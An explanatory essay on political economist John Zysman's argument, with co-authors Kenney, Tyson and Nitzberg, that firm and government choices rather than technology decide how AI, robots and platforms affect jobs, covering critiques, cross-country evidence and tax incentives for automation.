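# John Zysman's argument that policy choices, not technology, decide what AI does to work

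## Who John Zysman is and what he claims about technology and work

John Zysman is an American political economist and professor emeritus of political science at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2016 he and various co-authors have argued that firms and governments do much to determine how many jobs there will be and how good those jobs will be. In their account, firms choose what to use artificial intelligence (AI), robots and online platforms for, governments set the rules for those choices, and the technology does not determine the outcome by itself. They are responding to forecasts that infer job losses from what machines can do.

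Zysman came to the question from studying industry and the state. He earned his doctorate at MIT and in 1974 joined Berkeley, where he taught European politics and political economy. He has co-directed the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), a research group he helped found, since it opened in 1982, according to the profile *John Zysman* by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington. His early books, listed in the reference entry *Zysman, John*, include *Political Strategies for Industrial Order* (1977), on state, market and industry in France, and *Governments, Markets, and Growth* (1983), on finance and the politics of industrial change. According to the report *Where Will Work Come From*, his *Manufacturing Matters: The Myth of the Post-Industrial Economy* (1987) took up many of the questions about jobs that his recent work asks. A scholar with that background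 would expect a new technology to have different effects in different countries, and that expectation runs through everything he has signed on AI.

Zysman wrote almost all of this work with others. Martin Kenney and Laura Tyson wrote *Beyond Hope and Despair* (2019) with him. Kenney, a professor of community and regional development at the University of California, Davis, and a research director at BRIE, studies where firms locate production and the offshoring of services. Tyson, a labour-market economist and another co-founder of BRIE, chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and also wrote *Automation, AI & Work* (2022) with Zysman. Mark Nitzberg, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024) with Zysman and contributed its technical account of how AI systems work.

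### The claim of 2016

All of them oppose technological determinism, the view that a technology's own properties determine its social and economic effects, whatever people decide. A strict determinist would expect to predict what will happen to warehouse workers from what a warehouse robot can do, without asking who owns the warehouse or which country it is in. Few people defend this view explicitly. People more often assume it without saying so, as when they ask how many jobs robots will take.

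Kenney and Zysman set out their alternative in *The Rise of the Platform Economy*, an essay in the spring 2016 issue of the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The essay is about digital platforms, online systems such as Amazon or Uber that connect groups of users and set the terms on which they deal with each other. Kenney and Zysman compared the place of platforms in today's economy with that of factories in the industrial revolution, and suspected that platform owners were gaining more power than the early factory owners had. They declined to forecast the number of jobs because, they reasoned, people can list the routine jobs that software might take over but not the jobs that don't exist yet, so the balance can't be known in advance. They guessed that work would not run out, and that a growing number of jobs would have looser ties to an employer.

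In their account, the technologies "frame the choices to be made and the questions to be answered". The answers come from deployment, the decision to use a technology for a given purpose and within a given way of organising work. Deployment depends on "entrepreneurial initiative, corporate strategies, and public policies".

In discussing ownership, they compare Wikipedia, a Danish agricultural cooperative and Uber, which all ran digital platforms in 2016 but shared out the benefits quite differently. Wikipedia's network followed rules agreed by consensus. The cooperative's participants owned their platform and knew one another. Uber belonged to a small group of entrepreneurs and venture capitalists who stood to collect its value when they sold. Public authorities also responded differently to platforms, with some communities banning Uber and Lyft and others welcoming them.

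Kenney and Zysman drew on history for evidence, writing that electric utility grids, call centres and technical standards had market and social results that varied from country to country. They gave these cases one sentence without details, but later texts add a little. In *Intelligent Tools and Digital Platforms*, Zysman and Kenney (2017) cited the historian Thomas Hughes's point that each nation developed its own leading electricity firms, such as Siemens and AEG in Germany and Thomson in France. Zysman and Nitzberg added that American phone companies charged one fixed price for a line, however long the customer used it, so a household could stay connected to an early online service such as AOL for hours at no extra cost. Home use surged because of this pricing as well as the technology.

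Such cases, in which one technology leads to different results in two countries, show that the technology alone did not determine the results. But it does not follow that anybody chose them, because countries also differ in their wages, populations and existing industries. The case that best meets this objection involves a shock to trade and no new technology, but it is clear who decided and what they wanted. When cheap American grain flooded world markets in the later nineteenth century, Zysman and Nitzberg recall, Germany and France put up trade barriers, which in Germany protected the position of the landed elite. The Danes fed the cheap grain to cows and pigs and built a dairy industry.

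Electricity is an awkward precedent, as Zysman and Kenney partly admitted. Germany and France each developed their own electrical firms, but today's dominant platform firms come from the United States and China. Zysman and Kenney attributed this to network externalities, meaning that a platform becomes more useful to each user as others join, which favours whichever firm is already large. A country without such a firm still has choices about platforms, but fewer than it had about power stations.

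### How the first readers took it

The magazine printed five replies over its next two issues, four of them in *Assessing the Platform Economy* (2016), and none defended determinism. A management scholar at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa praised Kenney and Zysman because they "refuse any form of technological determinism", and thought it healthy that they left many questions open. An economics lecturer at Stanford's business school wrote that the debate over gig work was too heated and short on facts. The lecturer called for data in place of anecdotes, a new legal definition of employee and contractor, and benefits that workers could carry from one employer to the next. A professor of practice at Aalto University in Finland doubted that even the Nordic welfare states had an answer, since none of the proposals under debate there, including permanent payments without any duty to work,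 had produced a sustainable solution.

The one hostile reply came from a vice president of the Center for Global Enterprise in New York, who found the essay too American in outlook and too focused on labour. By this critic's count, the top American platforms had earned $1.3 trillion in profits over five years, compared with $217 billion for Asia's and $86 billion for Europe's. The critic concluded that platforms' weight in national innovation mattered far more than their "marginal impact on employment relations". Zysman and Kenney's own figures lend this some support, since in 2017 they put online gig work at perhaps 0.5 or 1 per cent of the workforce. But they expected that share to grow, and thought platforms also change work well beyond the gig economy, for instance in retail and publishing.

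In the fifth reply, *Politics of the Platform Economy* (2016), a vice president of the Kauffman Foundation went further than Kenney and Zysman had, calling the balance between platforms' good and bad effects "entirely a political question". The foundation has also paid for some of the group's research, according to the acknowledgements in the 2018, 2019 and 2022 papers.

Two of the friendlier replies treated the arrival of platforms as settled and left only the question of how to respond to them. The Stanford lecturer thought it next to impossible to reverse the platform economy, and the Aalto professor wrote that platforms and digitalisation are here to stay.

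### How much the authors leave to choice

The claim that choices matter can mean several things, and the authors' wording slides between them:

- Outcomes are wholly open. The same tools could lead to any pattern of work and income, and choice alone decides which.
- Choices determine outcomes in part, alongside the technology and other causes.
- The technology limits the options but does not select among them.

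The slogans of Zysman and his co-authors suggest that outcomes are wholly open. In *Work in an Era of Intelligent Tools and Systems*, a note for the German labour ministry, Kenney, Zysman and colleagues wrote that "Technology is not destiny" and called the future "ours to create". In *The Next Phase in the Digital Revolution*, Zysman and Kenney (2018) wrote that outcomes "are not inherent in the technology itself". Yet according to that article's summary box, social and political choices determine only "in part" whether tools will extend workers' skills or replace the workers. In the line under the article's title, digital technology itself "determines how (and even whether) people work". In the abstract of their 2022 essay, Tyson and Zysman wrote that the sharing of benefits depends "not simply" on technological design but on the design of policies. The essay's last sentence drops "simply",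 which leaves technology no role.

Zysman and his co-authors are more guarded in their detailed arguments than in their slogans. In 2019 Zysman and colleagues denied that technology is "an ineluctable force" but also called it "not entirely plastic". They distinguished conditions that policy can change, such as tax and labour law, from those it cannot, with demography as their main example. Tyson and Zysman stated this qualified view most exactly when they wrote that scientific advances determine whether a task can technically be automated, but not whether anyone will automate it. Sometimes the technology leaves almost no choice. Zysman and Nitzberg observe that chipmakers automate heavily because there is no other way to make the chips.

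Earlier choices also close off later ones. According to the 2016 essay, a technology path, once taken, "frames our choices", even though the technology did not determine which path people took at the start. Zysman and Nitzberg give the standard example of the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed in use because everyone had already adopted it. Software can restrict choices even more. Kenney and Zysman borrow the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's dictum that code is law, meaning that people can do online only what the program permits. They illustrate it with the dispute between the US Justice Department and Apple, in which a warrant had no effect unless somebody first changed the code. If this is right, people have the most choice early on, and a government that waits to see how a platform turns out may find that the platform's owner has already made the decision.

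People choose from a limited set of technologies at any one time, but over a longer period some of them also decide what those options are. Zysman and Kenney wrote in 2018 that policy choices are "part of the technological trajectories themselves". For example, a government that funds research into tools for nurses changes what hospitals will be able to buy ten years later. Zysman and Nitzberg cite the historian David Noble for the similar idea that technology "bears the social imprint of its authors".

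Judging by the texts, the authors hold the two weaker versions and use the strongest when they want to rouse the reader. One weaker version is that choices matter "in part," which someone who forecasts mass unemployment could accept without changing the forecast. The limiting version is more interesting because it is a stronger claim and could be false. It requires that firms have at least two workable ways to use a given tool, and that one of them is better for workers. If firms that replace their staff can always undersell firms that train them, competition will leave managers no real choice.

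### A darker forecast, the same claim

Between 2016 and 2024, Zysman and his co-authors became more pessimistic about the future of work but continued to argue that it depends on policy choices. In 2016 Kenney and Zysman thought the outcome could be either utopia or dystopia. From 2017 to 2019 they wrote more hopefully about augmentation, the use of a tool to extend what a worker can do, as an alternative to displacement, the loss of work for people when a tool takes over their tasks. By 2022 Tyson and Zysman expected AI "on its current trajectory" to worsen wage stagnation and inequality. They also doubted that there would be enough good jobs, by which they mean jobs with middle-class pay, safe conditions, legal protection, social insurance and prospects, but they remained optimistic that policy could offset the damage. In 2024 Zysman and Nitzberg applied the argument to generative AI, systems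 such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and code, and again rejected the "deterministic view" that AI must destroy jobs. Some of the growing pessimism probably comes from the change of co-author and of evidence, because the 2022 essay is based on thirty years of data on wages and employment, while the earlier papers relied on cases of particular firms and technologies. The pessimism is consistent with the argument, since policy could still change a bad trajectory. But because the argument is compatible with both hopeful and gloomy forecasts, neither kind of forecast supports it. Supporting evidence has to come from firms and countries that adopted the same tools and had different outcomes.

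## How firms' decisions turn the same technology into different jobs

If a technology does not fix its own effects on work, then somebody's decisions must come between the arrival of a machine and the change in a job. Zysman and his co-authors describe those decisions mainly in two papers, the 2018 article by Zysman and Kenney and the 2019 essay that they wrote with Tyson. Put together, the papers give a chain of five steps:

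1. A tool becomes available, such as a robot or a program that analyses data.
2. A deployment agent, the authors' name for a firm or public agency that decides which tools to develop and how to use them, fits the tool into a business model.
3. The business model treats workers either as assets to develop or as costs to cut.
4. That judgement shapes the division of work and the user interface, meaning the screens, controls and settings through which people operate the tool.
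5. The interface and the division of work determine which skills the job requires and how many people the firm needs.

The user interface is the least familiar link between firms' decisions and the jobs that result. Zysman and Kenney give the example of Word and Excel, which helped reduce the demand for secretaries while firms took on more staff assistants and computer specialists. Zysman also recalls an Italian machine-tool firm that built a simple control system on top of its sophisticated one so workers could take part in running production. The firm probably would not have paid for the extra layer if it had thought its workers had nothing to contribute.

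Zysman and colleagues offer most of this as hypotheses. They mention firms that compete through their workers' knowledge, such as the German toolmaker Trumpf. But they concede that this may be easier in specialised manufacturing than elsewhere, and leave open whether such cases generalise.

They also propose that tools develop differently from country to country because toolmakers build for customers who view workers differently. Their example is machine tools in the 1980s and 1990s, which Zysman and Nitzberg describe in more detail. Japanese factories grouped simple programmable tools into cells and relied on workers' know-how to keep the line flexible. German industry favoured complex machines that could do many jobs, and American firms often bought standard tools to replace workers one for one. So the technology had at least three workable forms. But the countries also differed in how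 many skilled workers a factory could hire, which may explain why managers viewed their workers differently.

### Who gains from an easier excavator

Zysman and Kenney's most concrete example of augmentation is an excavator made by the Japanese firm Komatsu. Japan was short of skilled heavy-equipment operators, and Komatsu responded with software that calculates the correct angle of the digging blade so that the machine does not dig too far. The excavator still needs an operator, but relative beginners can now do work that only highly experienced operators could do before.

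Beginners gain access to a better job, building contractors can hire from a larger pool of people, and Komatsu sells excavators. Experienced operators may earn less, because the machine lets beginners do work that used to require their skill. The loss may be small during a shortage of operators. In a country with plenty of operators, a contractor could buy the same excavator to hire beginners at lower pay. Zysman and Kenney remark that such augmentation often has "contradictory elements", but they do not discuss what this means for wages. Their source is a presentation by Komatsu, and they give no figures for the number of operators or their pay.

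The Komatsu case also involves two firms that decide how the technology is used, although the argument seems to need only one. Komatsu designed the interface, but the contractor decides whom to put in the cab and what to pay them.

### How a forecast of displacement could fulfil itself

Zysman and colleagues think that managers rely heavily on business literature and advisers in deciding whether workers are assets or costs. They cite temporary work in the United States as a precedent. Drawing on the historian Louis Hyman, they write that temp agencies and consulting firms such as McKinsey helped make temporary labour normal practice by spreading the belief that it was efficient. They suspect that systems integrators, firms such as Accenture that install and connect a client's new technology, have a similar influence now. An adviser can more easily sell a client savings within the existing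 organisation than a new role for its workers. Zysman and colleagues call this part of their argument speculation.

Zysman and Kenney argue that mass displacement could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If managers and investors believe that intelligent tools (their term for AI, robots, data analytics, platforms and related technologies) will inevitably replace people, they will fund substitutes for labour and neglect tools that would extend what workers can do. Firms will then buy what is on the market, and jobs will disappear partly because people acted on the forecast. Zysman and Kenney add that the search favours substitutes from the start, since it is probably easier to spot a task that a machine could take over than to see how a machine could make a worker more capable. Their claim assumes that the neglected tools would have been feasible and profitable, but nobody can observe how a tool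 that was never built would have performed.

An episode in the car industry suggests that business narratives influence what firms do, and that firms can change course when they see the likely losses. Helper, Martins and Seamans, in *Who Profits from Industry 4.0?*, recount how American and European carmakers, under pressure from Toyota, handed the design of whole sections of the car to outside suppliers. Consultants, academics and financial analysts encouraged them, with the computer industry as the model. The carmakers retreated when they realised that computer makers had lost power and profit to their suppliers by doing the same. A mistaken belief about automation might last longer if the benefits of the alternative are harder to see.

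### Whether it pays to treat workers as assets

Zysman and his co-authors first cite Zeynep Ton's book *The Good Jobs Strategy* (2014), which they say showed that even retailers of everyday goods can make money by investing in their workers and organising the shop so that those workers develop. Such cases show that the strategy can work in a business with thin margins, but finding out how often it works would also require counting the retailers that tried it and failed. Zysman and his co-authors do not connect Ton's shops with any particular digital tool, so the cases are relevant to the third step of the chain but do not test the later ones.

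Kenney and colleagues use Tesla as the opposite case in their note for the German labour ministry. Production problems in its highly automated factory led managers to acknowledge that people adapt better to unforeseen circumstances. The example shows that a firm can automate too much. But it covers only one factory at one time, and the problem seems to have been the robots' limits at that time, so the same decision might have worked with better robots.

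The note also gives the only figure comparing the productivity of firms that made different choices. Car-industry firms that see information technology as a substitute for labour average $10,000 less productivity per worker than those that see it as a complement. Kenney and colleagues call the result preliminary and credit it to research collaborators, but do not say how the collaborators measured productivity or over what period.

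The figure probably comes from a project by the economist Susan Helper and two colleagues, who surveyed American car-parts suppliers about this question. But Helper, Martins and Seamans (2019) do not report it in *Complements or Substitutes?*, a conference presentation of the project, and they list productivity among the outcomes they still had to study. They distinguish two styles of management. Taylorist managers, named after the engineer Frederick Taylor, separate planning from manual work and see machines as replacements for people. Pragmatist managers think the person closest to production knows things nobody else knows.

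An example from their other paper shows why that knowledge might matter. A large carmaker's camera system sometimes rejected good products. Staff eventually found that the cameras worked poorly on cloudy days when the sun stood at a certain angle to the factory's skylights. An analyst elsewhere, with only the camera data, would have had trouble working that out.

The survey's results are more modest than the $10,000 figure suggests. It covered 119 plants in 2018, with response rates of 15 to 30 per cent among suppliers contacted through carmakers and only 1 or 2 per cent in a sample drawn again from an earlier survey. Helper and colleagues scored each firm from 0 to 4 on how far it involved production workers in solving problems and interpreting data. The score had no detectable relation to whether a firm bought robots. Among the roughly 60 firms compared, each extra point was associated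 with a 7 to 9 percentage point higher chance that the firm reported better quality from its robots. The score did not predict lower labour or total costs, although Kenney and colleagues had written that firms with the complementary view cut costs more.

These are all correlations. A well-run firm may consult its workers and produce more per head, and a firm that makes complicated parts may need skilled people and earn more from each of them. Helper and colleagues warn that the quality of management may vary with its style. The survey supports part of the chain, because firms with the same kind of machine but different views of labour report different results. It doesn't show that the views caused the results, or that they changed how many people the firms employed.

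### When the interface belongs to a platform

Unlike a parts supplier, the owner of a digital platform often does not employ the people whose work it reorganises. In *Employment, Work, and Value Creation in the Era of Digital Platforms*, Kenney, Rouvinen and Zysman (2019) classify the people who create value around a platform by their relation to its owner.

| Group | Examples | Pay and conditions, in the authors' judgement |
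|---|---|---|
| Employees of the platform firm | Staff at Google or Airbnb | Salary and stock options; excellent |
| Contractors to the platform firm | People who clean data or vet uploads | Mostly low and insecure |
| Sellers on a marketplace | Amazon, eBay, Etsy | Low or insecure |
| Providers of services in person | Uber and Lyft drivers | Usually set by the platform; low |
| Remote freelancers | Upwork, Amazon Mechanical Turk | Agreed job by job; low |
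| Content creators | YouTube, Apple's App Store | A share of sales or advertising; large for a few |
| Makers of other organisations' websites | Any firm with a web presence | Varies widely |
| Unpaid users | Facebook, Yelp | Use of the service |

The same firm can thus treat some people as assets and others as costs. In 2012, Google Maps had about 1,100 full-time employees and 6,000 contractors, according to a press report the authors cite.

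For people outside the firm, the platform's code does much of what an employment contract does elsewhere. The owner can change the algorithms at will and keep secret the rules that decide who gets paid and which content is acceptable. It sees everything that happens on the platform and can adjust almost any setting in its own favour. On a marketplace, it can also launch a product that competes with a seller's and give it the better place on the page. An algorithm can disqualify an Uber driver without notice, and the app stops working. YouTube can cut off a creator's income from both old and new videos without explanation.

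Owners have these powers, but the authors do not measure how often owners use them. The authors also accept that many people like gig work and seek it out. In a later review, *Understanding work in the online platform economy*, Garcia Calvo, Kenney and Zysman (2023) regrouped the categories into work for the platform firm, work mediated by the platform and work affected by it. The last group includes industries such as advertising and restaurants, where a platform can reorganise the work of people who never signed up to it as workers.

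### The argument applied to generative AI

In their 2024 paper, Zysman and Nitzberg still make the central claim that jobs result from business decisions. They argue that analysts should not start with a list of tasks a model can perform, because tasks depend on what a firm sells and how it chooses to produce it. They would start with the industries where generative AI changes how firms compete, including professional services, materials and pharmaceuticals. In a law firm, for instance, a model drafts a brief and a lawyer checks it. The brief then costs less to produce, so the firm may sell more briefs and need as many lawyers as before. They cite a European Central Bank study in which employment rose within firms that adopted new technology. Total employment may not have risen, however, because a growing firm may take customers from rivals, which then cut jobs.

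They also give more weight to who decides. They cite work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that wages in the United States and Denmark fell within five years after a firm appointed a manager with a business education. They also cite Helper's project for the conclusion that Taylorist firms tend to hire outside integrators and that clients of integrators invest less in analysing their own data. The 2019 presentation gives this little support. In it, worker involvement was almost unrelated to the use of integrators, and firms that used them were more likely to keep their data in-house.

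The largest addition is a technical argument for keeping people "in the loop". Zysman and Nitzberg write that generative models predict from statistics without a model of how the world works. They invent facts, and nobody can fully explain their answers, so people have to train the systems, select the data and judge the output. An Air Canada chatbot, for example, promised refunds outside the airline's rules, and the airline had to honor the promise. Zysman and Nitzberg applied the argument to their own paper by revising and rewriting a first draft written by Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

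This argument fits awkwardly with the rest of their position. If people keep their jobs because the machine can't manage without them, then the technology's limits protect those jobs, and a better machine would remove the protection. Zysman and Nitzberg acknowledged that the limits might not last. They were describing the models of early 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Anyone who argues that deployment is a choice has to explain why a firm would keep people it could do without. That explanation has to come from the older argument that capable workers give a firm an advantage over its rivals.

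They want to change managers' beliefs as well as incentives such as taxes. They propose prizes and publicity for firms that use generative AI to extend their workers' skills. They would also set up a non-profit consultancy to design such strategies for individual firms, with money and board members from government, business and workers' organisations. Respected business leaders at the end of their careers would run it, and the first clients might pay only if the advice proved useful. They cite the French Planning Commission as a precedent, which tried to re-educate the country's business community under Jean Monnet after the Second World War. If consultants did spread the habit of replacing workers, another consultancy is a sensible response. They admit that creating one would be "difficult at best".

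### Whether competition leaves a choice

Advice will achieve little if firms that train their workers always lose customers to cheaper rivals that replace theirs. Managers' opinions about labour would then affect jobs only until firms that acted on the wrong ones lost out to competitors. Kenney and colleagues partly concede this when they write that trade pressure leads firms to seek quick productivity gains, and that weak unions make replacing workers the easy option.

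The best reply is that both styles of management survive in the same industry. Colombari, Geuna and colleagues, in *Digital Transformation of the Italian and US Automotive Supply Chains*, found Taylorist and pragmatist firms among car suppliers in both countries. Workers' involvement is linked to quality, and some customers will pay for fewer defects, which suggests how a firm that invests in its people could stay competitive. The reply is weaker where customers look only at price, because Helper and colleagues found no cost advantage. In those markets, the reply rests largely on the evidence from Ton's retailers. A survey taken at one date also cannot show whether one style is slowly replacing the other.

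Even where both styles can survive, a manager may not be free to switch. In *Who Profits from Industry 4.0?*, Helper and colleagues treat a firm's style as fixed because its parts support one another. A Taylorist firm that wanted to change might have to alter its hiring, pay, equipment and marketing together. Different firms can therefore create different jobs around the same robot, even though each has little choice about which jobs it creates. This is enough to refute technological determinism, but it doesn't show that firms are free to choose augmentation, as the authors urge them to do.

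### Whether the designer's intention predicts the result

Goldfarb, Gans and Agrawal object instead to the contrast between augmentation and automation itself. In their 2024 article *Automation versus augmentation*, they argue that a tool built to replace one person's skill can augment many other people. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill and taxi drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could now do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by their count more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber. When an AI system suggested responses to staff in a software company's call centre, the least skilled gained most, apparently because they learned what their best colleagues would have done.

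In their account, the effect on workers depends on whose skill the machine replaces. If it replaces a rare and well-paid skill, people with ordinary skills can enter the occupation, and in their economic model total labour income rises even though more workers compete. If all the workers are already skilled, wages can fall. Conversely, a tool meant to augment people may widen inequality when it helps those who already earn most, as Goldfarb and colleagues think the personal computer did.

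Komatsu's excavator fits this account at least as well as it fits Zysman and Kenney's, because the software automated the expert's judgement and augmented the beginner. The objection seriously weakens the proposal that governments should fund augmenting tools, since nobody can tell from a tool's design alone whom it will augment. It is less of a problem for the chain of decisions as a whole, in which the employer's decisions come after the designer's. Those later decisions matter in the case of Uber. Goldfarb and colleagues count the new drivers, but Kenney, Rouvinen and Zysman point out that casual drivers compete with full-time ones and depress earnings for all, on terms that the platform sets. Later decisions also matter in medicine, another of Goldfarb and colleagues' examples. They expect that AI that diagnoses illness could improve the careers of America's three million registered nurses,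 but only if hospitals and the law allow nurses to use it to make diagnoses.

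## What governments can change, and the evidence from different countries

Laws on who may diagnose an illness, tax codes, minimum wages and bargaining rights are among the many rules that influence what employers do with a new tool. Tyson and Zysman's 2022 essay is the group's fullest account of how much such rules matter. They forecast what AI will do to work if present policies continue, then argue from the experience of other rich countries that different policies would give a better result.

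### Three effects and a forecast

Tyson and Zysman divide occupations into tasks and ask what automation does to the demand for labour in each. They distinguish three effects:

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for people in tasks that machines take over.
- The productivity effect is the rise in demand for people in tasks that machines do not take over.
- The reinstatement effect is the creation of new tasks for people.

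An insurer that automates claims checking needs fewer clerks. If lower costs let it cut premiums and sell more policies, it may need more staff to deal with customers. It may also hire people to audit the software, a task that did not exist before.

Tyson and Zysman expect productivity, employment and wages to rise together in the long run. But technology can displace workers immediately, while the extra demand and new tasks that offset this displacement may take decades to appear, often in another region. Over the past thirty years, they write, displacement sped up, and the offsetting gains came later and were smaller than expected.

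Economists call much of the automation of that period routine-biased technological change, because it replaced people in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping and car assembly, and raised demand for them in non-routine ones. Older software could only follow steps a programmer had written down, but AI learns from examples, so it can take on some tasks that nobody could reduce to rules. Tyson and Zysman therefore describe AI as the same change "on steroids". AI makes robots more capable in places like warehouses and takes over a growing range of office work.

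Tyson and Zysman take their evidence on the middle of the labour market from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. From the mid-1990s to the late 2010s, the middle-skill share of employment fell by 11 percentage points, while the high-skill share rose by 9 and the low-skill share by 3. Tyson and Zysman print these figures as percentages, but the OECD's *What is happening to middle-skill workers?* gives them as percentage points. The middle-skill share started at just over 42 per cent, so it shrank by about a quarter. The OECD measures skill by pay, ranking occupations by their average wage.

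According to the same chapter, the number of middle-skill jobs held broadly steady, and their share fell because employment grew faster elsewhere, above all in high-skill occupations. Most of the adjustment came from young people who never entered middle-skill jobs, rather than from mass dismissals. In the mainly European data, 32.8 per cent of workers born before 1970 held such a job in their late twenties, compared with 26.5 per cent of those born later. People without a degree lost most, because they became more likely to start in low-skill work.

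Tyson and Zysman expect the pattern to continue. They think there will probably be enough jobs, provided governments keep demand high, because the workforce in rich countries is growing slowly, but they doubt that enough of those jobs will be good. Employment would move from office support, production and warehousing to health care, education, technology and the arts. Highly educated workers and owners of capital would gain most, and inequality would widen. Tyson and Zysman assume that AI will remain narrow, performing specific tasks and transferring little of what it learns to other tasks.

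Tyson still held much of this view on a Davos panel in January 2026. She said she saw no evidence so far of long-term technological unemployment, according to the transcript, Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026). She worried more about the transition and about who would benefit. She said new kinds of work had taken some forty years to develop, and the surplus from higher productivity in the digital revolution had gone to capital.

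Forecasts of this kind are open to a criticism that Joyce, Umney and colleagues (2023) make of research on work in *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work*. They argue that writers who reject technological determinism often return to it when they make predictions. They take the point from Howcroft and Taylor (2014), who called it "a relapse into the technological determinism" that such writers said they were avoiding. Joyce and colleagues also say that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat technology as an outside force, and Tyson and Zysman cite those two economists for their three effects.

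Tyson and Zysman's forecast depends on present policy, which answers the charge of determinism. They describe AI's "current trajectory" and include taxes, weak unions and shareholder control among the things that keep it on that trajectory. But they do not estimate how many more good jobs other policies would bring, so their argument that policy could change the outcome rests on their comparison of countries.

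### Why workers fared better in some countries

Tyson and Zysman argue that workers in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Canada fared much better than American workers, although all five countries faced the same technology and globalisation. No other advanced economy had as large a rise in income inequality, or as severe wage stagnation among ordinary workers, as the United States. They attribute the American result partly to shrinking union coverage and a minimum wage that fell in real terms. They attribute Germany's better result to broad bargaining rights, works councils (bodies that represent employees inside a firm), generous social insurance, a strong training system and a national minimum wage. They do not say which institutions helped in Sweden, Denmark and Canada.

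The OECD chapter gives the comparison some support. People who had finished secondary school but had no degree became less likely to hold high-skill jobs in most countries, but more likely to in Sweden, Germany, Norway and Denmark. The chapter notes that these four countries emphasise vocational training and have a tradition of cooperation between employers and unions, but it does not test whether that is the reason. Its data cover Europe and the United States, but not Canada.

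Quartz's *The middle skill job is disappearing in rich countries* reports earlier OECD figures showing that the middle-skill share of jobs fell in all 23 countries studied, so no set of institutions prevented the decline. The lost share went almost entirely to high-skill work in Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, but mostly to low-skill work in Greece and Japan.

These differences are hard to reconcile with strict determinism, but they do not show that policy caused them. Globalisation can affect countries very differently depending on what they produce. A country that sells machinery to China gains from trade that hurts one whose factories compete with Chinese goods. Demography matters too. Tyson and Zysman themselves expect slow growth in the working-age population to raise wages in some occupations, by amounts that vary by country.

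Germany's national minimum wage, one of the institutions on their list, was also introduced only in 2015, too late to explain most of a thirty-year difference. The successful countries followed different models. Denmark combines easy hiring and firing with generous unemployment support and help in finding work, which is quite unlike a system built around works councils. A stronger test would also include countries with powerful unions and generous welfare states where workers did badly. The comparison makes it plausible that institutions matter, but it does not show which one a government should copy.

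### What each policy would change

Training and help with changing jobs affect who can fill a job more than what the job is, because they act late in the process by which a new tool changes work. The OECD's finding about young workers suggests that schools and apprenticeships matter at least as much as mid-career retraining. Tyson said at Davos that community colleges should work closely with employers to learn which jobs they expect to create. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a survey of policies on AI and work, the United States spends little on training compared with other rich countries and gets a poor return. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills for a right to retraining.

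Wage floors and income support change what a job pays after the firm has designed it. Tyson and Zysman recommend minimum wages, tax credits for people in work and basic income supplements, particularly for service jobs that will remain badly paid. A higher minimum wage raises labour costs and may give a firm another reason to automate. Tyson herself said at Davos that firms with high labour costs in easily automated work have an incentive to "automate it away". A tax credit, by contrast, raises a worker's income at public expense.

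The main proposal for platform workers is to extend to them the protections that employees already have. Under a portable benefits scheme, a driver who works for three apps would build up sick pay or insurance in proportion to the hours worked for each, and would keep it after leaving. Platforms would also save less by using contractors instead of employees. Tyson and Zysman put platform gig work at only 1 to 3 per cent of total employment, though growing fast. The United States temporarily paid unemployment benefits to gig workers during the pandemic. The European Union went further in 2024 with a directive that requires member states to presume employment where a platform directs and controls the work.

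Other rules would limit the platform owner's power over the terms of business. Kenney and colleagues, in their note for the German labour ministry, list limits on contract terms, a requirement to give customers the sellers' contact details, data that users can take elsewhere, stronger competition law and support for user-owned platforms. They also ask whether a platform should see the data of businesses it competes with. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 restricts that practice for the largest platforms.

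Joyce and colleagues would warn against aiming such rules at platforms alone. They object to treating the "platform economy" as a new epoch, citing the New York taxi trade before Uber. Compulsory satellite tracking gave the city data that weakened drivers in pay negotiations. Compulsory card payments passed through taxi firms and brokers, who could make deductions before paying the drivers. A law that covers only algorithms or apps will miss the power that owners can gain from simpler technology such as card readers.

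Works councils and unions give workers a say earlier, when managers decide how to divide tasks between people and machines. They can object before the firm has bought the system. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI through a strike and a collective agreement in 2023. Few other Americans could do the same, since just under 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union, according to Brookings.

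Research funding and public procurement act earliest, because they affect which tools are available to buy. Tyson and Zysman complain that research incentives have favoured labour-saving technology. A government can change what it funds, and as a large customer it can also change which tools are worth making. The best evidence that this works quickly comes from American hospitals. About 10 per cent had electronic health records when a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to encourage their use, and nearly all had them less than a decade later. This shows that governments can speed up the use of a technology, but not that they can make it good for staff.

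### How taxes can favour a costlier machine

Taxes affect an employer's choice between hiring a person and buying a machine. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

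The following example applies those rates to an invented firm. The firm can give a task to a worker who wants $30,000 a year after tax, or to a machine that costs $160,000. The machine loses $16,000 in value each year, and investors want a return of $16,000 a year after tax. Without taxes, the worker costs $30,000 a year and the machine $32,000, so the firm hires the worker.

The labour tax applies to the whole wage, so at 25.5 per cent the firm must pay $30,000 ÷ 0.745, or about $40,300. The capital tax applies only to the return after depreciation, so at 5 per cent the machine costs $16,000 + ($16,000 ÷ 0.95), or about $32,800. The firm now buys the machine, although the machine uses more resources to do the same work.

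| Tax on labour | Tax on equipment | Yearly cost of worker | Yearly cost of machine | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $30,000 | $32,000 | Worker |
| 25.5% | 5% | $40,300 | $32,800 | Machine |
| 25.5% | 25.5% | $40,300 | $37,500 | Machine |
| 18.22% | 26.65% | $36,700 | $37,800 | Worker |

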